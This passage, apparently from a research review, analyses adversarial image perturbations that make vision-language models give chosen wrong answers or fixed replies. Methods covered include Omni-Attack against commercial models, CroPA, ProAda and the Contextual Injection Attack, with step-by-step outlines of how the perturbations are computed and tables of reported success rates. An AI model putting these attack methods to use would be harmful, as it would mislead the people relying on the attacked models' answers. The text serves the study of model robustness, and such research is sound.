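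Kwak and colleagues also tested four models on 100 questions from VQA v2. SAGA lowered their average accuracy from 71.3% to 44.3%, although neither its attention map nor its target caption depended on the question. M-Attack, an earlier method that perturbs randomly chosen parts of the image, lowered it to 46.9%, so most of the drop in accuracy required neither the question nor an attention map.

### A chosen wrong answer from commercial models

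*Omni-Attack* (2026) targets a known question and a chosen wrong answer, but without access to the victim's gradients. A short answer such as "Paris" provides little detail to use as a target with a CLIP model, so the attackers give a language model the question and the wrong answer and have it describe a picture for which that answer would be right. They then give a language model the description and the question, without the image, and generate a new description if that model doesn't return the wrong answer. They also turn the descriptions into pictures with an image generator. The perturbation moves the photograph's features towards these descriptions and pictures, and away from a caption of the original.

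According to the Paper Notes summary of *Omni-Attack*, the attack with a budget of 8/255 made GPT-4.1 give the chosen wrong answer to 71.8% of the questions it had answered correctly on clean images. The rates were similar for GPT-4o (69.8%), Qwen3-VL 30B (67.1%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (65.8%), but much lower for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (13.9%). Doubling the budget to 16/255 raised the two Claude rates to 46.8% and 44.7%. Random noise of that size almost never produced the chosen answer on GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7.

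These were multiple-choice questions, so the prompt listed the wrong answer as an option. The test resembles Xu and colleagues' Gold set, where the target answers are plausible, and does not show whether an attacker could make GPT-4.1 answer a colour question with a number.

Questions about text in the image were harder to attack, with a success rate of 25.2% on GPT-4.1 at 8/255. To find the text relevant to such a question, *Omni-Attack* erases one piece at a time and checks whether the answer changes. It then perturbs only the relevant text and a margin around it. In its tests on GPT-4o at 16/255, this succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.5% when the perturbation could cover the whole image.

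Where the image is perturbed clearly matters here, which fits the weak confinement view. *Omni-Attack*'s explanation is that a perturbation spread over the whole image may alter other information instead of the relevant text. However, the test counts only the chosen wrong answer, so the 1.5% may leave out other misreadings that the wider perturbation caused.

Success rates from these studies are not directly comparable, even for the same attack on the same model. M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4.1 57% of the time in Kwak and colleagues' tests but only 2.8% of the time in *Omni-Attack*'s. *Omni-Attack* limited perturbations to 8/255 instead of 16/255 and required one specified answer, while Kwak and colleagues required only a caption similar to the target.

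In September 2026, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. These models are newer than those tested in *Omni-Attack*, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones still. The attack steers the model towards the content of a chosen picture and isn't fitted to one question, so its success rates don't show how well *Omni-Attack* would work on the same models. They do indicate that the low rates for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 didn't mean later Claude models would be immune. Nie and colleagues also found that longer reasoning didn't reliably protect a model and sometimes made the attack more effective.

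## Whether an attack made for one question spoils the answers to others

An attacker who knows the question can usually force a wrong answer to it, but someone may later ask the model something else about the altered picture. According to the weak form of the confinement view, the model will then often answer correctly. Researchers can test this by attacking a picture through one question and then asking the model many others about it.

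### Fifty questions about each picture

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on InstructBLIP with the Vicuna-7B language model, using their set of 32 images with 50 questions each. All the attacks in the table use projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 and push the model away from its original answer. They differ in which questions the attacker uses to compute the perturbation.

| Questions used in the attack | VQA score, all questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
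|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.00 | 94.29 | 69.68 | 66.98 |
| One random question from the dataset | 62.81 | 85.68 | 60.13 | 45.20 |
| One of the image's own questions | 57.07 | not given | not given | not given |
| All 50 test questions | 42.41 | 71.13 | 50.59 | 17.56 |

The attack on all 50 questions lowers the score by 35.59 points. An attack on just one of the image's own questions lowers it by 20.93 points, about 59% as much. An attack on one random question, usually unrelated to the image, lowers it by 15.19 points, about 43% as much.

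The 57.07 is an average over all 50 questions, apparently including the one the attacker used. Even if that question's score dropped from 100 to zero, the average would fall by only 2 points, so at least 18.93 points of the 20.93-point fall come from questions the attacker never used. An attack on a single question therefore spoils many other answers too, but clearly fewer than an attack on all 50 questions.

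A separate perturbation for each question could do at least as much damage, so the 35.59 points aren't the most possible. The larger attack also used far more computation, taking 7,788 seconds compared with 208 for the attack on one question.

### Protection or overfitting

Two explanations fit the missing 41%. A new question may direct the model to evidence that the attack left intact, or the attacker may have overfitted the perturbation to details of one question that don't recur in others.

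If the question protects the model, an attacker who doesn't know the other questions shouldn't do much better under the same limit on the perturbation's size. If the problem is overfitting, computing the perturbation differently should also spoil the answers that survived. Rewording the attacked question might also restore the right answer, even though the answer depends on the same evidence.

Zhang and colleagues' own results favour overfitting as the explanation. They also ran an attack that uses one random question but disturbs the Q-Former's output instead of the final answer. With the same model, images and budget, the score fell to 45.70, a drop 91% as large as the one from the 50-question attack. An attacker who didn't know the questions could therefore have changed most of the answers that survived the first attack. It is unclear whether this attack used the same question for all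 20 steps, because their pseudocode draws a new question at every step but they later present redrawing as an improvement to the method.

Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, tested the effect of rewording the question. They attacked LLaVA-7B on 1,000 examples from VQA v2 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacks ranged from a single large gradient step to 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) or of Auto-PGD, a variant that adjusts its own step size. A language model then reworded each question without changing its meaning or answer, and LLaVA answered the new version about the same altered image.

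| Attack | Score with the original wording | Score with the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.00 | 68.30 |
| Single step | 57.19 | 59.01 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 27.07 | 58.03 |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps | 26.73 | 48.84 |

With the original wording, PGD lowers the model's score by 42.93 points and the single-step attack lowers it by 12.81. With the new wording, the drops are 10.27 and 9.29 points. Almost all the extra damage from PGD's longer search therefore depended on the exact wording. Auto-PGD's damage carries over better, with a drop of 19.46 points under the new wording, or 45% of its drop under the original.

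This result is especially informative for LLaVA because its design gives the language model the same visual input for both wordings of the question. If the model answers the new wording correctly and isn't just guessing, that input must still contain the evidence for the answer. In that case, the attack steered the language model's reply to one wording without erasing that evidence.

An experiment on image captions supports this reading. Bhagwatkar and colleagues placed a meaningless string of letters and digits before the request for a caption. A PGD attack had cut LLaVA-7B's score for agreement with human captions from 119.02 to 22.84, and adding the string raised it to 105.35. A random string can't direct the model to an undamaged part of the picture or tell it anything about the scene. They suggest that models attend more closely to their inputs when those inputs are hard to relate to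 each other, but the attack's overfitting to the exact prompt is a simpler explanation.

The experiments did not include an attacker who expects the user to rephrase. Such an attacker could compute the perturbation over several wordings of the question, so the recovered points don't measure how safe rewording every question would make a user.

An attack made for one question can leave traces when the model answers an unrelated one. In *PIP*, an earlier paper from the group behind the 50-question test, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used such traces to detect altered images. They attacked InstructBLIP using each image's own question, then asked about every image, "Is there a clock?" They recorded how much attention each of the language model's 32 layers gave to each of the 32 visual vectors as the model produced the first word of its answer. They trained a simple classifier on these attention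 values from 5,000 clean and 5,000 altered images and tested it on 2,000 new images. It detected 96.5% of the altered images, and 98.97% of the images it flagged were altered.

Even a decision tree that used only two of the 1,024 attention values sorted about 88% of the images correctly. InstructBLIP's Q-Former receives the question, so the visual vectors for the clock question can differ from the ones the attacker worked with, but asking a question the attacker never considered doesn't return the model to its normal processing. The answer about the clock may still be right, because a shift in attention doesn't always change the reply. Weaker attacks were much harder to detect, and the classifier caught only 38.2% of the images altered with a budget of 2/255.

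### An attack on the main object, and the science questions

Before these results, the main evidence for confinement came from a 2023 paper by Cui and colleagues, published at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2024. None of their attacks uses a question. For VQA v2, the attacks push the image encoder's output away from a short text that names the main object, such as "a photo of a sheep". ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, has no object labels, so the researchers used a one-sentence description of each picture, written by LLaVA, instead. They tested PGD, Auto-PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, each at a normal and a strong setting. For the first two, the normal budget is 8/255 and the strong one is 51/255, which leaves obvious marks.

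In the best-known result, the models' accuracy on ScienceQA fell by only 8.10%, while their "visual counterparts" lost 99.73%. The counterparts are the image encoders alone, and the second figure is the drop in how often they match a picture with its description, which is the task the attack tries to spoil. The comparison is therefore between the task under attack and a different one, which provides answer options and often a paragraph of background text.

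The same attacks did much more damage on VQA v2. These are the scores under PGD:

| Model | ScienceQA: clean | 8/255 | 51/255 | VQA v2: clean | 8/255 | 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 71.59 | 68.77 | 64.75 | 78.43 | 64.38 | 51.22 |
| BLIP-2 | 74.71 | 69.71 | 63.06 | 66.94 | 50.60 | 42.43 |
| InstructBLIP | 45.08 | 40.66 | 39.67 | 76.07 | 56.33 | 42.77 |

Cui and colleagues conceded that the text in ScienceQA is often enough to find the answer. *MMICL* (2023) reports that, of the 2,017 test questions that come with an image, 1,012 require a person to understand the image and 1,005 do not. One of the 1,005 is about which of two named frogs is adapted to hide among dead leaves. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) reports that a language model can solve over half of ScienceQA without any image, a figure it takes from *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large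 Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which tested 22 language models on text alone.

If the attack does damage only on questions that need the image, the drop on those questions is about twice the average. LLaVA's drop of 6.84 points under the strong PGD attack becomes 13.6, and BLIP-2's drop of 11.65 becomes 23.2. Even these figures may understate the loss of visual information, since a model can still choose the right option by luck or from its wording. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* of a question about the colour of a sidewalk. The picture shows the answer, but the question and its options already strongly favour "gray".

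Removing the image is a more direct check. In *MM-BigBench* (2023), the language model Flan-T5-XXL, working from the text alone, came within 6.7% of BLIP-2 on ScienceQA. Cui and colleagues' version of BLIP-2, which contains the same language model, lost 5 points under the normal PGD attack and 11.65 under the strong one. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but attacking the image seems to lower accuracy about as much as removing it. The small fall on ScienceQA is therefore weak evidence that the question protects visual information, because the image added little to accuracy even before the attack.

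How much there is to lose varies enormously between benchmarks. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared the accuracy of five commercial models with and without the image. The image added 77.3 percentage points on DocVQA, which has questions about scanned documents, but only 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark. According to *MMGist* (2026), models that saw only the text still answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. Robustness results are easier to compare if they give the share of the image's contribution that the attack removed:

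$$\frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{blind}}},$$

where $A_{\text{blind}}$ is the model's accuracy without the image.

Cui and colleagues didn't measure blind accuracy on VQA v2, but the 43.01 that a model scores from the question alone can serve as a rough substitute. By that measure, the strong PGD attack removed everything the image contributed for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and 77% of it for LLaVA. The normal attack removed about 68% for BLIP-2, 60% for InstructBLIP and 40% for LLaVA, so an attack on the main object at 8/255 seems to leave usable visual evidence. In the 50-question test on InstructBLIP, the attack on all the questions also brought the score down to the blind level, and the attack on one of the image's own questions removed about 60% of the image's contribution.

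To support their conjecture that an attack mainly spoils answers about the attacked object, Cui and colleagues pointed out that LLaVA's accuracy fell most on questions such as "what animal" and "what color". It fell much less on questions beginning with "Is", "Has" or "Can", which they took to concern the periphery of the scene. But yes-or-no questions are much easier to guess. The same pattern appeared in the 50-question test, even though the attacker targeted every question. The score fell by 23.16 points on yes-or-no questions and by 49.42 on the "other" type. The pattern therefore doesn't show that a question about the background is safer than one about the main object.

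Their individual examples are just as hard to interpret. After a strong attack on a photograph of a white parrot, LLaVA described it as a painting of a forest with strange creatures. Asked how one could tell that the location was tropical, LLaVA correctly mentioned palm trees, but it could have guessed this from the question, which calls the location tropical. LLaVA and InstructBLIP still gave the right colour for the parrot, the object under attack, although BLIP-2 called it orange.

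To test whether extra text helps, Cui and colleagues asked models to name the main object in a picture and added a one-sentence description of the correct kind of object to the prompt. Under the strong PGD attack, this raised InstructBLIP's accuracy from 3.66% to 71.61%. But the description practically contains the answer. Under the strong Auto-PGD attack, BLIP-2 with the description scored 98.43%, slightly higher than its 97.67% on clean images, presumably because it stopped using the picture.

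A second version of the experiment does not reveal the answer in the question. LLaVA is asked 20 questions, each describing one kind of object and asking whether it is present, and the most confident reply determines the answer. The normal PGD attack lowered accuracy from 98.42% to 65.30% in this version, and from 87.51% to 48.25% with the plain question. The loss was 33 points instead of 39, so the added text helps somewhat, though far less than the first experiment suggested. Part of that help may come from choosing among 20 candidates instead of naming the object freely.

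### A perturbation designed to depend on the question

In the work described so far, the attacker did not try to leave any answers unchanged. Bai and colleagues made preserving some answers an explicit goal in October 2026 with ProAda, a method for making a model reply "Unknown" only to "harmful" prompts, meaning those that invade privacy.

The objective has two parts. Let $h$ be a harmful prompt, $g$ an ordinary one, $f$ the model and $\delta$ the perturbation. The first part is

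$$\min_{\delta}\,\max_{\tau}\; L\big(f(x+\delta,\,h+\tau),\ \text{``Unknown''}\big),$$

where $\tau$ is a small change to the vectors that represent the prompt's words. The second part keeps the model's reply to an ordinary prompt close to its reply on the clean image:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta,\,g),\ f(x,g)\big).$$

The computation alternates between them:

1. At every step, ProAda changes the image to make "Unknown" a more likely reply to a harmful prompt.
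2. At every fifth step, it shifts the harmful prompt's vectors in the direction that makes "Unknown" less likely, so that the image has to work against a harder version of the prompt.
3. A simple classifier checks whether the shifted prompt still counts as harmful. If it doesn't, ProAda discards the shift.
4. At every ninth step, ProAda changes the image to bring the reply to an ordinary prompt back towards the original one.

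Bai and colleagues tested perturbations of 200 photographs on BLIP-2, using 1,650 steps and a budget of 16/255. They computed the perturbations with 20% of their 240 harmful prompts, which cover 24 categories, and 5% of their 190 ordinary prompts. The model replied "Unknown" to 93.0% of the harmful prompts and gave nearly its original answer to 92.4% of the ordinary ones.

The test includes the prompts used in the computation, but they can't explain the result. If every harmful prompt used in the computation succeeded and these prompts made up a fifth of the trials, the success rate on the others would still be about 91%. But the new prompts closely resemble the old ones. Many of the harmful prompts repeat a formula, such as asking whether something is partially obscured or can identify an individual, so the result is weaker evidence about privacy questions that are worded differently.

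The two rates also measure different things. For an ordinary prompt, success means that the new reply scores above 0.9 for similarity to the original, whether or not the original was right. The score compares a language model's internal vectors for the words in the two replies. For harmful prompts, Bai and colleagues also report the rate under a looser criterion that counts any changed answer, and it is almost the same, at 93.1%.

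Even without the second part of the objective, an attack can leave some ordinary answers intact. In tests on the same model and ordinary questions, an earlier method that used only harmful prompts left 82.0% of the ordinary answers intact, while CroPA, also using only harmful prompts, left 55.3%. CroPA also alters the prompts during the computation to make a perturbation work on more of them. How far the damage spreads therefore depends heavily on how the attacker computes the perturbation.

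The classifier matters for the same reason. When Bai and colleagues removed it from a version of ProAda that gives the two parts of the objective equal weight, the share of ordinary answers left intact fell from 95.5% to 61.7%. Without the classifier's check, the shifted prompts can presumably come to resemble ordinary questions, so the perturbation spoils those answers too. Without any shifts to the prompts, 89.1% of ordinary answers stayed intact, but the model refused only 65.0% of the harmful prompts instead of 80.6%.

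ProAda also worked on LLaVA-1.5, where the model refused 98.3% of the harmful prompts and kept 77.6% of its ordinary answers. Since LLaVA's visual input doesn't depend on the question, the difference between refusing and answering must arise inside the language model. One fixed visual input can in effect act as an instruction that applies only to some questions. The question can thus strongly influence what a perturbation does, but here that is because the perturbation's maker chose which answers to spoil.

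An attack can force a reply that doesn't suit the question. With "0" as the target instead of "Unknown", ProAda succeeded on 99.0% of the harmful prompts, many of which ask for names or places. With "metaphor" as the target, the success rate was only 35.5%. Bai and colleagues found no link between success and the target's length or meaning, which suggests that the language prior doesn't reliably block answers that don't fit the question.

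This control depends on access to the model that will answer. When Bai and colleagues computed images on BLIP-2 and tested them on InstructBLIP, only 53.8% of the replies to harmful prompts changed, and 9.6% became "Unknown". On LLaVA-1.5, only 10.4% changed. Over 96% of the ordinary answers were preserved on both models, but on LLaVA-1.5 that is mostly because the perturbation had little effect on the answer to any question.

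## Attacks computed over many questions at once

A perturbation fitted to one question tends to depend on that question's exact wording. An attacker can reduce this dependence by computing the perturbation over a set of questions, still based on the model's answers. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, measured how much this helps and proposed a stronger method, CroPA, which alters the questions as well as the image during the computation.

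In their main attacks, which are targeted, they try to make the model give one fixed reply, usually "unknown", whatever the user asks. They chose this word because models seldom use it, so few trials succeed by accident. They also tested requests for a caption or a one-word label, and "prompt" here covers these as well as questions.

### From one prompt to ten

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the image, $T$ the target reply and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ the prompts. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

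$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{j=1}^{k} L\big(f(x+\delta,\, q_j),\, T\big),$$

where the loss $L$ is low when the model is likely to produce $T$. With $k=1$ this is the single-prompt baseline, Single-P. With several prompts it is the multi-prompt baseline, Multi-P.

CroPA adds a second perturbation, $\tau$, to the vectors that represent the prompt's words inside the language model:

$$\min_{\delta}\,\max_{\tau}\; L\big(f(x+\delta,\, q+\tau),\, T\big).$$

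This is the contest between image and prompt that ProAda later adopted. The computation runs as follows:

1. Pick one prompt at random from the set, together with the shift it has built up so far.
2. Run the model on the altered image and the shifted prompt, and compute the loss for the target reply.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and pull it back if it leaves the budget.
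4. After every $N$ such steps, move the prompt's vectors a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. At the end, discard the shifts and keep only the image.

The user's question is therefore ordinary text, and the attacker controls only the image. The algorithm printed in the paper computes both gradients with the unshifted prompt. This is presumably a misprint, because the shifts would then never affect the image.

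Luo and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo-9B, an open version of the Flamingo model, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They counted a trial as a success only if the reply was exactly "unknown".

| Prompts tested | Single-P, one prompt | CroPA, one prompt | Multi-P, ten prompts | CroPA, ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the particular image | 39% | 69% | 86% | 98% |
| General questions | 24% | 52% | 67% | 92% |
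| Requests for a label | 21% | 38% | 64% | 70% |
| Requests for a caption | 5% | 17% | 31% | 34% |
| Average | 22% | 44% | 62% | 74% |

The image-specific questions come from VQA v2. The general questions, such as whether a chair is noticeable or how many clouds appear, suit almost any picture. On both kinds, a perturbation computed over ten prompts did far better than one computed over a single prompt, and shifting the prompts added another 12 to 25 points. On captions, shifting ten prompts added only three points. But the same method made BLIP-2 reply "unknown" to 84% of caption requests, so captions aren't always hard to attack.

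CroPA's advantage also depends on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, its average on Flamingo was 45%, compared with 39% for Multi-P, but Multi-P did better on labels and captions.

### A shared target makes the attack easier

Forcing one chosen reply across many questions was easier than merely changing the replies. Luo and colleagues also ran CroPA as an untargeted attack, which pushes each answer away from the original. With ten prompts, it changed 62% of the answers to general questions and 77% of those to image-specific ones. The targeted version made Flamingo answer "unknown" to 92% of the general questions and 98% of the image-specific ones. For BLIP-2, the figures were 86% and 90%. Nearly all of those replies must differ from the original answers, so the targeted attack also changed more answers than the untargeted one.

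The likely reason is that the untargeted losses conflict. If the right answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to another, a perturbation that pushes the model towards "no" makes the first answer wrong but reinforces the second. With "unknown" as the target for both questions, the same perturbation can push both answers away from the right one. ProAda shows the same pattern more weakly. Bai and colleagues report that its untargeted version performed slightly worse, at 89.1% instead of 92.5%, but needed only about a twentieth of the steps.

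Disrupting an answer is therefore easier than steering it for a single question, but not always for many. Over a large set of questions, a gradient-based search can work better when it aims for a target answer, even if the attacker doesn't care what the model replies.

### Why more prompts stop helping

The gain from additional prompts fades quickly. These are the average success rates for "unknown" over all the kinds of prompt:

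| Prompts used in the attack | Flamingo, Multi-P | Flamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, Multi-P | BLIP-2, CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 44% | 34% | 60% |
| 5 | 56% | 70% | 58% | 82% |
| 10 | 62% | 74% | 71% | 86% |
| 50 | 57% | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| 100 | 60% | 77% | 69% | 92% |

Using more than ten prompts does not improve Multi-P, but it still improves CroPA a little. On BLIP-2, CroPA with one prompt did slightly better than Multi-P with five.

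Untargeted attacks level off similarly. When Zhang and colleagues added random questions to their attack on InstructBLIP's answers, the VQA score fell only from 62.81 with one question to 57.61 with ten and 54.53 with twenty-five. The differences beyond fifteen questions are within the variation between runs. Even twenty-five random questions lowered the score much less than the test questions themselves did.

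With 100 prompts on BLIP-2 and the same budget, CroPA succeeded on 92% of trials and Multi-P on 69%. Perturbations that work on most of the remaining prompts therefore exist, but Multi-P doesn't find them. This counts against reading a plateau of this kind as evidence for the confinement view, in which some questions' answers are safe from any perturbation computed without those questions.

Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the space of possible prompts each method covers. They averaged the word vectors of each prompt and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The prompts that CroPA had shifted lay almost entirely outside the area of the originals, and one set of prompts covered a wider area after shifting than the original set and a second set combined. The nearest real word to each shifted vector was always the original word. They concluded that CroPA reaches inputs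 that no readable sentence could produce, so adding more sentences can't replace the method.

The plots are weak evidence for this. They use t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but does not preserve distances or areas, so an ellipse drawn around a cluster is a poor measure of how much space the prompts cover. Bai and colleagues drew the same conclusion from a similar plot for ProAda, which has the same limitation. The word lookup also allows another explanation. If every shifted vector is still closest to its original word, the shifts are small, and CroPA may work mainly because it keeps the image's effect from depending on fine details of the prompt's representation. That would fit the finding that rewording a question undoes much of the effect of an ordinary attack on LLaVA.

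Another experiment in the CroPA paper supports the idea that harder prompts make a better attack. When the attack updated the image and the prompt together, a prompt step size of 0.001 led to a higher final loss than some smaller steps, but the best success rate on other prompts. At 0.01, the prompt changed too fast for the image updates to keep up, and the success rate was the lowest.

The number of steps may also contribute to the plateau. CroPA uses one prompt per step, so unless the attacker runs more steps, each prompt gets a tenth as many with 100 prompts as with ten. Both Multi-P and CroPA were still improving after 1,000 steps.

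### Putting the target into the context

An attacker can also make a perturbation work on unknown questions without using more prompts. In *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) begin by observing that an image altered by CroPA often keeps its original meaning. In one example, the target was "poison" and the picture showed a horse. Given a prompt to categorise the picture, BLIP-2 produced the answer that the horse was eating the poison.

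Their Contextual Injection Attack uses the fact that a language model makes a prediction at every position in its input, not only where the answer begins. In BLIP-2, the first 32 positions hold the visual vectors, the next ones hold the prompt, and the answer follows. The attack has a loss for each of these three parts. For the target "dog":

- the visual loss, $L_v$, is low when the model predicts "dog" at the positions of the visual vectors;
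- the text loss, $L_t$, is low when it predicts a sentence such as "this image shows a dog" at the positions of the prompt;
- the output loss, $L_o$, is low when it produces the target in its answer.

With the weights that Yang and colleagues chose, the total is

$$L = 0.36\,L_v + 0.24\,L_t + 0.40\,L_o .$$

Only the image changes, as in Multi-P. During the computation, the prompt positions seem to hold meaningless characters such as "@" instead of sample questions. Average success varies slightly with the character, from 82.0% for "+" to 89.1% for "!".

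Yang and colleagues tested 21 target words on BLIP-2 with CroPA's prompts and a budget of 16/255.

| Method | Labels | Captions | Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-P | 51.7% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 37.0% |
| Multi-P | 61.0% | 51.8% | 28.5% | 47.1% |
| CroPA | 83.0% | 71.7% | 47.8% | 67.5% |
| Contextual Injection Attack | 93.0% | 85.6% | 71.9% | 83.5% |

The attack also came first on InstructBLIP, with 62.4% against 40.5% for CroPA, and on LLaVA, with 59.1% against 33.9%. On BLIP-2, the visual part alone gave 48.7% and the text part alone gave 44.7%, about the same as Multi-P. It isn't clear whether these reduced versions kept the output loss. If they didn't, the jump to 83.5% may come as much from restoring that loss as from combining the visual and text parts.

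The comparison probably makes CroPA look weaker than it is. For the target "unknown", Yang and colleagues measured success rates of 55.5% for CroPA and 32.6% for Multi-P, while Luo and colleagues had reported 86% and 71% for the same version of BLIP-2 and the same budget. The two groups used different images and settings, and they may also have counted successes differently. Yang and colleagues define success as misleading the model, and they give "A dog in this image" as an example of their attack's output, which would fail an exact match.

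The single-prompt attack succeeded on only 4.9% of LLaVA's prompts, compared with 28.3% for InstructBLIP, whose visual input varies with the prompt. LLaVA's low rate fits poorly with the visual-damage view, since its visual input doesn't depend on the question and one might expect damage done through one prompt to affect the others. The models differ in many other ways, but a perturbation can evidently force a reply to one prompt without encoding that reply in the visual input in a form that other prompts elicit.

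### What a second group could reproduce

Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments in *Revisiting CroPA*, using the original code. They confirmed that CroPA beats both baselines for a range of target replies and numbers of prompts, improves with more steps, and still beats the baselines when the model also receives two example images. On Flamingo, with "unknown" as the target reply, they measured 29% for Single-P, 61% for Multi-P and 77% for CroPA, close to the original 22%, 62% and 74%. For the other five targets in the original test, CroPA's average was within five percentage points of the published figure.

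Some results were less consistent. Success rose with the number of steps on average, but not steadily for each kind of prompt. With two example images, CroPA's success fell from 42% to 3% on captions but stayed above 94% on questions. Luo and colleagues had found a smaller fall on captions, from 34% to 26%.

Computing the attack for 50 images took Mittal and colleagues more than six hours on a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory, or over seven minutes per image. An attacker has to repeat the computation for each new image, because a perturbation made for one image almost never forces the target reply on another.

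Mittal and colleagues tried to improve CroPA by replacing its random starting noise with a better starting perturbation. They use an image generator to make a picture from the target text, then adjust the perturbation until the vision encoder's output for the altered photograph resembles its output for the generated picture. This extra stage takes 20 to 25 seconds per image. On BLIP-2, they report that it raised average success from 84% to 93% for "bomb", from 82% to 88% for "very good" and from 85% to 93% for "too late". Most of the improvement came on captions and labels, and success on image-specific questions rose by less than four percentage points at best.

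These gains need checking, because for two further targets, "unknown" and "I am sorry", the CroPA and Multi-P figures listed for BLIP-2 are identical to those the paper gives for Flamingo, so they can't serve as a baseline for BLIP-2. The starting point plausibly matters, since two opposing updates can settle in quite different places depending on where they begin. *CroPA++*, which presents the same kind of initialisation, lists sensitivity to the starting point and heavy computation among the practical limits of cross-prompt attacks.

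The reproduction by Mittal and colleagues contradicts Yang and colleagues on which attack is stronger. For the target "bomb" on BLIP-2 at 16/255, Yang and colleagues measured 93.6% for the Contextual Injection Attack and 70.7% for CroPA, while Mittal and colleagues measured 42.0% and 84.3%. In each paper, the stronger attack was the one its authors were developing or building on. The ranking remains open until someone runs both attacks with equally well-tuned settings, but CroPA beats Multi-P on BLIP-2 in both papers.

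A later test also found a smaller difference between the baselines and CroPA. When Bai and colleagues computed both kinds of perturbation over privacy questions, Multi-P succeeded on 84.0% of such questions and CroPA on 91.3%. When they used all kinds of question, those rates were 88.5% and 93.8%. The methods differed much more in their effect on ordinary questions. Even when computed over all kinds of question, Multi-P left 77.8% of the answers to ordinary questions nearly unchanged, while CroPA left 43.1%. This partly supports the coverage explanation, since CroPA's main advantage was on questions unlike most of those it had used.

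### Which replies an attacker can force

Luo and colleagues compared six target replies on Flamingo and concluded that success is unlikely to depend on a target's meaning or length. CroPA's average success rate ranged from 55% for "not sure" to 87% for "metaphor", although "not sure" is a much more natural reply for a model. The target made little difference on image-specific questions, where rates ranged from 86% to 99%. It mattered more for labels and captions, where "not sure" succeeded on 30% and 17% of prompts, respectively, and "metaphor" on 92% and 62%.

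None of those six replies names a visible thing, so the test could not show whether such targets are easier. The wider range of targets in Yang and colleagues' BLIP-2 experiment suggests that they are:

| Target | CroPA | Contextual Injection Attack |
|---|---|---|
| "fish" | 91.7% | 97.5% |
| "cat" | 91.6% | 94.5% |
| "gun" | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| "no" | 54.6% | 93.5% |
| "yes" | 46.9% | 89.1% |
| "good" | 60.9% | 86.7% |
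| "sorry" | 38.0% | 68.4% |
| "sure" | 50.3% | 57.5% |
| "bad" | 62.5% | 37.0% |

Yang and colleagues sorted all 21 words into three groups. CroPA averaged 82.2% for common words such as "cat" and "flower", 67.6% for harmful ones such as "gun" and "poison", and 52.7% for what they call emotional words, which include "yes", "unknown" and "sorry". The order was the same for the other three methods. So success on BLIP-2 does depend on the kind of word, even with CroPA. Mittal and colleagues endorse the original claim in their introduction but also observe that CroPA does poorly on labels and captions with abstract targets such as "too late" and "not sure".

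Yang and colleagues suggest three explanations, which are only partly convincing. The first is that common words do best because they appear most often in training data, but "yes" and "no" are among the most common answers, and under CroPA they did much worse than "gun". The second is that safety training may block harmful words, but OPT-2.7b, the language model in this version of BLIP-2, is a base model without such training. The third, that emotional words correspond to nothing an image could show, fits the averages better but doesn't explain why "good" reached 86.7% with their attack and "bad" only 37.0%. The low rate for "bad" had a partly technical cause, because it rose to 55.3% when the researchers spread the "@" characters through the text.

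Some of the difference between targets arises without any change to the pixels. When Yang and colleagues put a false sentence of the form "This image show dog" before the prompt, BLIP-2 gave the false answer in 74.4% of trials for "dog" and 45.0% for "fish", but only 11.3% for "unknown" and 11.8% for "sure". The language model therefore repeats some words more readily than others, although "This image show sure" also makes less sense as a description of an image.

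Attacks also succeed more often when the target suits the prompt. A request for a label is normally answered with a word like "cat", while most of the test questions are answered with "yes", "no" or a number. Averaged over the seven common words, CroPA succeeded on 95% of label requests and 65% of questions. The stronger Contextual Injection Attack succeeded on 99% and 82%. The single-prompt attack produced "yes" or "no" on about 36% of questions but only 11% of label requests, though some of the answers to questions would have been the same without an attack.

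This supports a weaker version of the view that the language side limits which wrong answers an attack can produce. An answer that doesn't fit the question is harder to force, but a strong attack usually forces it anyway. Under attack, Flamingo answered "metaphor" to 96% of general questions, most of which ask whether something is present or how many there are. The attention models of 2017 rarely gave answers of the wrong type, even when the attacker knew the question. Those models chose from a fixed list of common answers, whereas a vision-language model can write any text. Its training also includes many replies that have little to do with the form of the question.

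The easiest target replies vary with the model and method. "Metaphor" was the most successful of the six replies with CroPA on Flamingo but the least successful of seven with ProAda on BLIP-2, where "I am sorry" reached 98.5% and "unspeakable" 77.5%. Words for visible things may still be consistently easier targets, because an attacker can push a photograph's features towards those of a real fish, whereas no particular picture corresponds to "bad".

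## Attacks on the visual features, before any answer is formed

An attacker can also work on the visual features alone, without choosing a target answer. Chaturvedi and Garain did this in 2019 with their reverse attack, which copies the features of another picture. At the time, VQA models took their image features from networks trained to classify photographs.

### Copying the features of another picture

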